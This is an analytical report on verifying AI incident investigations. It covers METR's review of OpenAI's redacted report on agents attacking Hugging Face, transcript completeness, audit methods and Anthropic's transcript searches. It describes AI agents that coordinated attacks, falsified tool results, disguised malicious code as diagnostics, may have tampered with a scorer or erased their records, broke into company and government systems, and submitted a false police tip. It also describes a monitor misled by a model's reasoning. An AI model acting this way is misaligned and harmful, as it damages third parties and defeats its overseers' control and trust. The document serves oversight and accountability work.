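The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' reasoning. METR's private report quoted more than 100 raw passages, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR chose the thirty it considered most important and paraphrased some of the others. It put paraphrases in curly braces and used angle brackets to mark the parts it was unsure about.

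The marks are useful, but a paraphrase can lose details that readers need. On 11 July an agent found a way to make its transcript show one command while its machine ran another. In METR's paraphrase, the agent thinks it might pass its task by intercepting its own submission and returning the correct flag. METR warns in a footnote that it may have misunderstood, and that the agent may instead have planned to intercept commands from the scoring system. Tampering with the scorer would be a more serious attack than faking a submission. Someone who knew the software well might be able to tell which the agent meant from its own words, but those aren't public. METR left out another passage, on whether a similar technique would work, because it was too unsure about it.

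OpenAI also removed facts and figures.

| Subject | What OpenAI removed | What readers cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' budgets | How much more work each agent could do before its run ended | How much an agent gave up when it risked its run to help others |
| Container resets | How often they happened and how METR counted them | The true size of each wave of resets, because METR may have rounded the counts in a way it does not describe |
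| The internal research model | Some context on how OpenAI trained and used it | METR's understanding that OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour |
| Other companies | Names of services not yet publicly linked to the attack | Whether those companies' records agree with the transcripts |

One agent agreed to end its run for an experiment even though it had what METR calls a very large budget left. Readers can't tell whether it gave up an hour of work or several days.

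The redactions also prevent readers from checking METR's estimate of how much activity its transcripts had lost to container resets. METR could estimate the length of some resets fairly confidently and assumed that the others were similar, which implied that resets had wiped out 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. METR thinks this figure is too high and estimates that 3–4% of activity was lost. OpenAI had METR remove its method for estimating the length of a reset and its reasons for roughly halving the figure.

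Readers can still check the result against a second estimate. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and found that two clearly came from periods lost to resets. If resets had wiped out 7.5% of messages, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer such messages only about 2% of the time. This supports METR's lower figure, but not strongly, because both messages came from the same agent and a share of messages is not the same as a share of running time. An investigator who has to withhold a method can give readers something to check by publishing a second estimate that does not depend on it.

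### The model that OpenAI withdrew

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model. OpenAI says in a statement quoted by METR that it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted [the model] from research access" after the incident. METR had no way to test the model. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either, but METR could not confirm this.

As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can test METR's main explanation of the attack, which is that the agents were mistaken about the scorer. An investigator with access to the research model could give it the same impossible tasks, but tell half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag, not how they got it. If METR is right, those agents should usually submit the flag and stop. If they still break into other systems, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. An outsider could run this experiment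 on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not apply to the research model.

Encryption at least preserves the model, as long as someone keeps the key. OpenAI could give an outside party a hash of the encrypted file now without revealing anything about the model. If an investigator later got permission to run the model in a secure place, they could use the hash to confirm that OpenAI had not changed the file since depositing the hash. They would still need to check that the file contained the July model, which they could do by computing how likely the model was to produce the text in the July transcripts. The July model should give that text a much higher probability than a different model would.

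### What the redaction summary statement promises

The cover of METR's report has a one-sentence "redaction summary statement". METR evidently worded it carefully, and each part limits what METR promises.

The statement applies "except where explicitly noted in this report," so it does not cover the redactions that METR marks in the text, some of which may be important. METR says it does not think the missing details about resets were material to understanding the incident, but it offers no such judgement where it notes the missing context on how OpenAI trained the research model.

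The phrase "OpenAI redacted" covers what OpenAI took out of the report. It does not cover records that OpenAI never gave the team, anything METR left out on its own initiative, or the changes of emphasis and tone that METR made after OpenAI's comments.

METR's phrase "no additional information that was important" leaves open whether OpenAI removed other information that METR considered unimportant. METR made a similar statement in its May report on four developers, the *Frontier Risk Report*. There, it noted a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". The companies also removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text. METR does not say whether it applied the same standard in August, so some removals may be unmarked.

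The phrase "to our conclusions" limits the statement to METR's conclusions, which answer the seven questions in its agreement with OpenAI. If an early draft had mentioned an email in which a manager told staff to ignore an alert, and OpenAI had removed that mention, the statement would still have been true, because none of the seven questions concerned how staff responded to alerts.

Within these limits, the statement has some value, because the investigators who put it on the cover had read the originals. METR would have had to qualify it if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap. Readers can therefore reasonably conclude that METR knew of no hidden fact that would overturn its answers. Whether OpenAI had good reasons for what it removed remains unclear to them, because METR mostly repeats OpenAI's reason, intellectual property,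 without saying whether it agrees.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had been more forthcoming about redactions in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In those reports, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk, and METR criticised the evidence and reasoning. The reviews were not incident investigations.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the report both with and without its redactions and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR used four criteria:

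- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. They covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data. Only two were material to METR's assessment. One covered an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the other covered the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the contents of both with METR, and METR agreed that they should stay private. METR could not verify the estimate, so it had to trust Anthropic's calculation.

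Private access also led to a correction. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The public can see METR's questions but not Anthropic's answers. To check for misrepresentation, METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

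METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, assesses five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR judged that publishing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. It also thought that the public safety label should have mentioned operational security, and that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

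These are small complaints, but they show that a reviewer can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR also marked where private information had changed its mind. For example, it withdrew an objection about why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, because Anthropic had privately explained the cause to METR, but readers don't know what that explanation was.

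METR published two versions of this review, one for the draft it received in February and one for Anthropic's March revision, along with a list of objections it had dropped. METR (2026) recommends the February version because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. The August investigation would have benefited from the same practice, since readers can't compare the final report with the versions METR sent OpenAI earlier that month.

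The third review shows why counting redactions can mislead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had no specific redactions to assess, but Anthropic's argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none believed it met the threshold. Five had initially suggested that it might, and Anthropic had followed up with each. METR learned privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published sentence was inaccurate.

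METR also saw the questionnaire. The most sceptical answer option was that the chance was below 50%, which is far too broad to show that a risk is very low. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the survey. A report with no redactions can therefore still withhold the most important evidence.

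Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before publication. It asked for no changes in October, and METR reworded one minor point in March. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews, though METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

Outside review was still not automatic in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could request an external review of that month's risk report but had not.

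### Legal rules for withholding information

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to these arrangements voluntarily. Older legal methods of controlling what a party can withhold differ mainly in who can question a decision to withhold.

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety documents that the law requires it to publish. It may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A court or regulator might therefore be able to compare the originals with the published version later.

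However, the rule applies only to documents such as a developer's safety framework and its reports on new models. It would not have covered OpenAI's voluntary account of the July attack, or METR's. It does not require anyone outside the company to check the developer's reasons at the time of publication. California also exempts developers' incident reports to the state from its public records law.

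American freedom-of-information cases give outsiders a better chance to object. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a law professor had asked for a federal agency's evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The appeals court in Washington recognised that he could hardly argue about documents he had never seen, so it required the government to provide an itemised index linking each withheld document or passage to a legal exemption and explaining why the exemption applies. This is now called a Vaughn index. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret part.

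With such an index, a requester can challenge one entry and accept the rest. An entry for the August report might read: "Two sentences on why METR lowered its estimate of lost activity from 7.5% to 3–4% were withheld because they reveal how OpenAI's containers restart. METR read the full text and considers it relevant to completeness." The reason in this example is invented, but such an entry would tell readers what kind of information was missing and let them ask whether OpenAI could have released one of the sentences. Agencies sometimes write vague entries, and readers cannot confirm from the index alone that its descriptions are accurate. The freedom-of-information law covers only federal agencies, not private companies.

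When the parties still disagree, a judge can read the withheld records in private. The agency has to justify withholding them, and the judge can order their release. The August arrangement had no such review. METR could object to a redaction or qualify its statement, but OpenAI had the final say on non-public information.

Private inspection works best for a small number of disputed passages. A judge could read the 100 or so reasoning passages in METR's private report in a day, but the transcripts would take longer. The judge might also need a technical adviser to explain why a detail was valuable to a competitor. The side seeking the records can't point out what the judge missed, because it hasn't read them.

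Parliaments can also take evidence in private. Private hearings suit cases like the June break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics service, where a company might have to describe a weakness in a government system that others could still exploit. Under the Australian Senate's rules, before a committee hears a witness in private, it must explain that it can publish the evidence later and that the Senate can order publication. Disclosing the evidence without permission can be a criminal offence.

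A Senate committee could therefore hear from OpenAI how its agent reached the non-public Medicare files, question the agency responsible, and publish the transcript once the agency had fixed the weakness. OpenAI could ask for secrecy but would not control how long it lasted. For verification, this is an advantage over the August agreement. Still, until the committee published the evidence, the public would have to trust its members' account, and most members would need expert help to judge a technical explanation.

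### How to protect secrets and still allow checks

Developers have good reasons to withhold some incident evidence. Transcripts can contain people's private messages or working passwords. A detailed description of a flaw can help someone exploit it before the owner fixes it. Evidence can also reveal training methods that developers spent heavily on and competitors would like to copy. But these reasons call for different measures, and deleting a passage is rarely the least restrictive one.

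| Reason for secrecy | What a developer could publish instead | What readers could still check |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The passage with a consistent code in place of each person's name | Whether the same person appears in several places, and what they did |
| An exploitable flaw | A general description now and the full passage after the repair | Everything, after a delay |
| Trade secrets | Percentages or ranges in place of exact amounts, and paraphrases checked by a second outsider | Proportions, and the general meaning of a passage |

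Privacy is usually the easiest interest to protect. If a report calls someone "user 17" throughout, readers can follow that person's part in the incident without learning who they are. The investigator can keep the list of names in case a court needs it. The label may not be enough when surrounding details identify the person, and then the developer has to remove some of those details too.

Developers should stop withholding details of a flaw once releasing them is no longer dangerous. The Hugging Face credentials that agents posted on the message board, for example, became much less dangerous once Hugging Face had replaced them. A developer could set a date for reconsidering each such redaction. It could also publish a hash of the withheld passage combined with random data, which would prevent readers from guessing the text and checking it against the hash. When the developer released the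 passage and the random data, readers could verify that the passage had not changed since the hash was published.

Trade secrets are a harder case because they can remain valuable for years. But many of the August redactions hid exact amounts when a proportion would have been enough. METR could have written that an agent gave up 80% of its budget without revealing the budget's size. It could have scaled the graph of resets so that the largest wave equaled 100, and told readers it had done so. Proportions would reveal much less than exact amounts about how OpenAI runs its agents, though OpenAI might still object that they reveal something.

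The limit of thirty quotations is a crude way to protect a trade secret. It is easy to apply and restricts how much of the model's reasoning a competitor can study, but it treats an agent's expression of excitement the same as a passage that reveals something about its training. OpenAI could instead have reviewed the 100 or so passages individually and let METR quote the harmless ones. For the rest, a second outsider bound by the same confidentiality terms could have compared METR's paraphrases with the originals and published any disagreement. This would have taken perhaps a day or two and revealed no more to competitors.

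An itemised index of redactions would improve verification the most for the least burden on the developer, which already knows what it removed and why. A careful entry need not reveal the secret. The reviewer could add whether it had read the original, whether it agreed with the reason and whether the passage affected its conclusions, as METR did for Anthropic's five redactions. A neutral reader with the power to order publication would then need to examine only the entries on which the reviewer and the developer disagreed.

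## Can outsiders show that nothing is missing?

Investigators can see where something has been redacted, but a record that was never exported leaves no visible gap, and the usual checks on a data set do not reveal that it is missing.

Suppose a developer's system holds 1,000 transcripts from an incident. An engineer searches for them by the name of the test the agents were taking and finds 900, because the other 100 runs used an older name for the same test. The engineer exports the 900 with a manifest that lists a hash for each. The investigator counts 900 files, recomputes the hashes and finds that they all match the manifest. These checks don't reveal the 100 missing transcripts, which the engineer left out by mistake.

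### What a manifest can reveal

*The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) describes an archival standard that the Library of Congress and many universities use to move and store digital collections. A "bag" is a folder that contains the files, at least one manifest and some notes about the shipment. It is "complete" if it has every part the format requires and every file its manifest lists, and "valid" if it is complete and every hash matches.

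The engineer's 900 transcripts could make a complete and valid bag. "Complete" means that the bag contains every file listed in the manifest, and the engineer wrote the manifest from the export.

| What went wrong | Would the BagIt checks reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Five files disappeared during the transfer | Yes, because the manifest lists them |
| A disk error changed a file | Yes, because its hash no longer matches |
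| Someone added a file without listing it | Yes, because the manifest must list every file |
| Someone changed a file and updated the manifest | No, unless the recipient has the original manifest |
| The search missed 100 transcripts | No |

Kunze and colleagues say that the format gives strong protection against accidental corruption but "is not designed to be secure against active attacks". It also has optional fields for the total number of files and for the bag's place in a series, such as "1 of 15". These help a recipient notice that a whole shipment is missing, but the sender fills them in and may enter a question mark if the total is unknown.

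A developer could help by adding the number of records in the system, the exact search used and the number of records it excluded. In the example, an investigator who read "900 of 1,000" would ask about the other 100. The investigator would still depend on the engineer's count, but a false count is a specific statement that someone may later have to defend.

### What an independent search adds

It is better if the investigator runs the search. With access to the system in the example, the investigator could list every test name in it, notice the older one and retrieve all 1,000 transcripts. The investigator would also know which search produced the export and could repeat it. METR's team could not do this at OpenAI, which ran the searches itself. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers now have employee-level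 access to Anthropic's internal systems, which might let them run such searches there.

An independent search can still be too narrow. In August, METR used an AI model to search all of its transcripts for agents communicating anywhere other than the main message board. The search missed one method, in which agents wrote messages in the "property" fields of Artifactory entries. METR found it through a different search, for agents trying to delete messages. METR had written both searches and had every transcript in the set, so OpenAI's control of the data did not cause the first search to miss the method.

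The source may also be incomplete. If another 50 runs in the example had crashed before saving a transcript, even a perfect export would contain only 1,000 of the 1,050 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting at Anthropic that switched off both the blocking and logging of dangerous requests. An outsider who exported every logged warning would have found none from those chats and might have concluded that nobody had asked anything dangerous.

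### The direction of the test

Auditors have the same problem when a company leaves transactions out of its accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the body that oversees auditors of American listed companies, explains why checking the recorded transactions does not reveal the missing ones. An auditor can ask every customer on a company's list of unpaid bills to confirm what they owe. All of them may confirm it, but the auditor will not contact a customer whose bill the company never recorded.

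A larger sample does not solve this, because even an auditor who checked the whole list would miss the unrecorded bill. The PCAOB distinguishes this kind of error from sampling risk, the chance that a sample happens to differ from the whole. The auditor has to start from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded sales by checking a sample of shipping documents against the sales records, and for unrecorded purchases by starting from payments the company made later.

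To check whether transcripts from an AI incident are missing, investigators can start from some other trace of what the agents did and look for the matching transcripts. METR's tracing tests started from the message board, so a message without a matching transcript showed that something was missing. METR also built a database of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, but it notes that this method could not have identified missing transcripts. A message from a run outside the set would not have had an author in the database.

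Shipping documents are useful partly because a warehouse produces them for its own purposes. The message board was also separate from the transcripts, but OpenAI held both. If someone deleted a message before OpenAI copied the board, a sample could not include it.

| Start from | Look for | What this could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on the board | The transcript of the agent that wrote each one | Missing transcripts of agents that posted | Agents that never posted, and deleted messages |
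| Hugging Face's server logs | The agent command behind each request | Attackers without a transcript | Agents that never reached Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's list of the runs it launched | A transcript for each run | Whole runs missing from the set | Gaps within a transcript |
| A cloud supplier's network records | The agent action behind each connection | Outside contacts that no transcript explains | Anything that stayed on one machine |

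METR's tracing tests used the message board. Hugging Face's logs would be the best source to add, because OpenAI never controlled them and they cover the attack itself. A list of launched runs would also help, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and METR had about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could give a reason for leaving out each run whose transcript METR didn't have, and an investigator could check a sample of those reasons.

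### The tracing tests of August

METR ran its first tracing test on the second visit, when it had about 285 transcripts. It took 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and looked for the agents that had written and read each one. Based on what it found, METR judged that 15 of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It found the writers of three of those 15. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the writers of six.

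OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to a writer. METR thinks the true share was slightly higher because the search missed some writers.

On the third visit, METR had about 1,300 transcripts and drew a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, this time including messages on any subject. It traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to an agent but not to a specific action. It could not find a writer for the remaining message. METR's breakdown adds up to 101, apparently because it lists one message from an automatic script under two headings.

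The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, calculated from the counts by the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson). The interval is the range of true shares that fit the sample reasonably well.

| Test | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first test, messages about the attack | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| OpenAI's search for the same 15 | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
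| OpenAI's larger test, messages about the attack | 25% of about 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| METR's final test, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| METR's final test, agent found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to nearly 100% |

METR was right to warn that it could be missing important events, and the early tests were accurate enough to show this. Even at the top of the widest interval, the first set would have included the writers of only about two-thirds of the messages about the attack. The share was much lower in OpenAI's larger test.

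The change from three writers to six shows a weakness that the intervals do not capture. The 15 messages and the transcripts were the same both times, so sampling chance cannot explain the difference. If OpenAI's six matches were right, METR's search had missed at least half of the writers it could have found.

There may also have been an error in the other direction, because METR used the context of a message's writer and readers to decide whether it concerned the attack. If the transcripts of all those agents were missing from the set, METR had less context and might not have counted the message, so the 15 messages could have favoured agents whose transcripts METR already had. OpenAI's test was less prone to this error if its staff could recognise the 300 messages from their text alone.

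#### How strong is "well over 95%"?

From the final test, METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board. The lower end of the interval is the true share, *L*, at which a sample of 100 would give 99 or more traced messages only 2.5% of the time:

100 × *L*⁹⁹ × (1 − *L*) + *L*¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

METR's best estimate is 99%, but the lower confidence limit is about 94.6%, so the sample alone does not quite exclude 95% at the usual level of confidence. If the true share were 95%, METR would have traced 99 or more messages about 4% of the time. If it were 97%, that would have happened about 19% of the time, which is not unusual. The sample therefore supports "probably over 95%" well. "Well over" is a reasonable estimate, but the sample does not establish it.

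A larger sample would have given a more precise estimate. If METR had traced 990 of 1,000 messages, the interval would have been about 98.2–99.5%. OpenAI had drawn 2,000 messages for its own test days earlier, so a sample of that size was feasible. Tracing every message thoroughly would have taken more computing time, though.

The result also measures messages, not agents. Suppose 1,200 agents in a data set had each sent 50 messages, while 200 agents outside it had each sent one. The missing agents would be one in seven of all the agents but would have sent only 0.3% of the messages. A random sample of 100 messages would have only about a 28% chance of including any of theirs. An investigator who wanted to know how many agents were missing could list the names on the board, sample from the list and look for a transcript for each name. A quiet agent would then be as likely to enter the sample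 as a busy one, although names are an imperfect guide because an agent could use several.

### Why the agents can be present and their actions missing

The 99 and 93 figures differ because an agent's transcript may not include everything the agent did. If an agent posted ten messages and its transcript stops after the seventh, an investigator can link all ten to the agent but can see it writing only seven. METR estimates that its set captured "well over 95%" of the agents and a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

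Three of the six messages without a matching action were posted between half an hour and about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript had ended. Two came from periods that a container reset had erased. METR could not explain the sixth. Its separate estimate that resets erased 3–4% of activity fits these results, and transcripts that ended early account for some of the rest.

The missing few per cent may not be typical of the rest, because agents that interfered with the system may have been more likely to damage the record of what they did next. METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that some resets followed agents' attempts to break out of their containers and falsify tool results. In one case, the transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a result, probably because the agent had crashed its own container or the service that ran its commands.

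Missing records matter most for findings that something never happened. METR found no case in which an agent deliberately triggered a reset to erase its recent history. But a reset would have erased the agent's last steps before it, so METR might have missed a successful attempt. METR is still fairly confident that no agent succeeded before the end of 13 July, because agents discussed the problem at length on the board and kept reporting failures. Those messages survived the resets, so they are better evidence on this point than the transcripts.

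Under the PCAOB's rule for items an auditor cannot examine, the auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if all of them turned out to be wrong. If it would, the auditor needs other evidence and should also consider why the documents are missing. By this test, the 7% of activity missing from the July transcripts is far too little to change METR's finding that agents cooperated on a large scale. But a single missing episode could contradict the finding that no agent rewrote earlier entries in its transcript.

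### What the sample could not reach

Even a perfect score on the tracing test would have applied only to messages still on the main board, and agents had other ways to communicate. Some requested pages with invented names from a software hosting service, so that Artifactory stored the names where other agents could read them. These stored names formed an earlier message board, which was active about five hours before the main one. Other agents shared files through outside services or Hugging Face data sets.

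OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory. METR says its own understanding is consistent with that, but it did not investigate the figure carefully. The estimate leaves out communication outside Artifactory. METR's searches suggest this was a small minority, but METR searched transcripts that OpenAI had mostly chosen because they mentioned the main board, so agents that preferred another channel could be missing from both the board and the transcripts.

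The test shares this weakness with the rule that OpenAI used to choose most of the final set. The rule selected ExploitGym runs whose transcripts mentioned the board, and the test checked whether the agents that posted on the board were in the set. If OpenAI applied its rule correctly, almost every agent that posted should have been in the set. The high score is good evidence that OpenAI applied the rule to nearly all the relevant runs, and that few messages came from agents outside ExploitGym. It does little to show whether the rule was broad enough.

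An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would not have affected the score, and METR's count of about 700 attackers includes only agents that used the board. Some agents may have attacked without it, since about 100 transcripts in the first set did not match the later rule, though not all of those agents necessarily took part in the attack. Checking Hugging Face's logs against the transcripts would be the most direct way to find any such attackers.

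The sample also ended on 13 July. It cannot show how complete OpenAI's records are for the training runs in May, the agents' administrator access to Artifactory in late June, or the takeover of research machines on 19 July. An investigator of those events would need new samples from records made at the time.

### When AI agents do the tracing

METR had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for each message. METR told the agent to search exhaustively and prompted it to try more creative methods if the first attempt failed.

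Such an agent can make the set look less complete than it is by overlooking a writer whose transcript is included, or more complete than it is by matching a message to the wrong transcript. Overlooked writers were a problem in the first test. The instructions for the final test probably reduced that problem, but an agent told to keep trying also has more chances to accept a doubtful match.

The 93 exact matches are fairly reliable, because each depends on finding the command that posted the message. A person can open the transcript at that command and compare the text, which would expose any match the tracing agent had invented. Any errors in this figure are therefore more likely to be overlooked writers, which would make the true share higher.

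The other six matches are less certain. For some, the tracing agent relied on clues such as the writer's name and the subject of the message. If all six were wrong, the share of messages with a known agent would fall from 99% to 93%, with an interval of 86–97%, which would still be far better than the first set. For this share, 93% is a cautious estimate and 99% is METR's best estimate.

#### Searches for bad behaviour

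Overlooked evidence is a bigger problem in searches for particular kinds of behaviour. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read all of its transcripts twelve times, each time looking for something different, such as attempts to deceive people or delete messages. When the model flagged something harmless, a person or another agent could review the flag and reject it. For example, a search for agents that considered alerting humans produced ten results, of which METR accepted between three and six. Reviewers mostly did not read the passages that the model left unflagged, so they were much less likely to find mistakes there.

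METR knows of several cases that searches missed. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified tool results. METR discovered this during follow-up work and then ran a dedicated search, which found 96 transcripts with successful falsifications. That search still missed a falsification by the agent that had founded the message board, so METR treats 96 as a minimum.

Other errors affected the analysis itself. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early graph, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the team could check thoroughly in six days, and METR did not have time to read much of the output from some searches.

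GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described the submission as a network diagnostic. The model's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested the concern might be overstated, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

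These errors would mostly make the agents look better than they were, but METR warns that the summaries could also exaggerate how impressive or well coordinated the agents were. METR also could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, since the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis.

Investigators can measure how much a model's search misses by planting known falsifications in the data. If they add 50 realistically falsified transcripts and the model flags 40, it has missed 20% of them. The result applies only to similar falsifications, and subtler ones would be harder to find. Even so, a statement that the model found no subtle falsification would be more informative if it included the number of planted examples the model caught.

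### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

A developer with full access to its own systems can also miss an incident. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

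In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems during a test. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent searched for those transcripts and missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and discovered the January incident when it scanned that set.

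Much like the engineer in the example of 1,000 transcripts, Anthropic had searched the wrong population, so even a perfect reading of the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the January incident. Preparing the data for outside review made Anthropic look again at what it had, which helped to correct the error before the outsiders had read anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. They included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many other tests, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. The search had two stages:

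1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

The number of transcripts searched, which The Next Web put in its headline (*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*), does not show how likely the search was to find an incident. The best evidence of that is Claude's detection of all four known cases. By the same method as the intervals above, four successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 40%. The four were also not a random sample, because Anthropic's earlier searches had already found them, so they may have been easier to find than any incidents that remained.

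A model's written reasoning might mislead an AI reviewer into missing an incident that nobody yet knows about. In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested whether one of its AI monitors would have caught the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A different system reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, and it did find the Mythos 5 incident.

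Because Anthropic's search started from transcripts, it could not have found a run whose transcript was missing. Anthropic could check for missing transcripts by sampling outgoing connections from its test machines' network records and looking in the transcripts for the action behind each one. A connection without a matching transcript would reveal a gap. The test partner's server records might serve the same purpose, if the partner kept them.

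METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, which gives it a chance to check whether the evidence is complete. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. This gives METR more to check against than it had at OpenAI. METR could first ask for a list of every test environment that had internet access, since an incomplete list caused Anthropic's original mistake.

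Anthropic kept finding new cases in its review after September. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes an October report on models that had interfered with federal, state and local government sites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 entered a false tip about an unsolved homicide in a form on the Philadelphia police's website. In another, Mythos 5 found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly.

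These cases do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's September statement, which covered only incidents at least as severe as the first four. A false tip is less serious than breaking into a company's systems. But the statement depended on Anthropic's judgement of severity, and readers could easily have taken it to mean that the search had found nothing else. A count of the less serious cases, with a short description of each kind, would have prevented that misunderstanding.

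The Philadelphia case also left a record outside Anthropic. The police department told reporters that the tip was dated 18 July and had been marked as spam. An investigator could start from that record and look for the matching transcript, as an auditor starts from a shipping document. But the police had no reason to connect the tip with Anthropic until the company told them.
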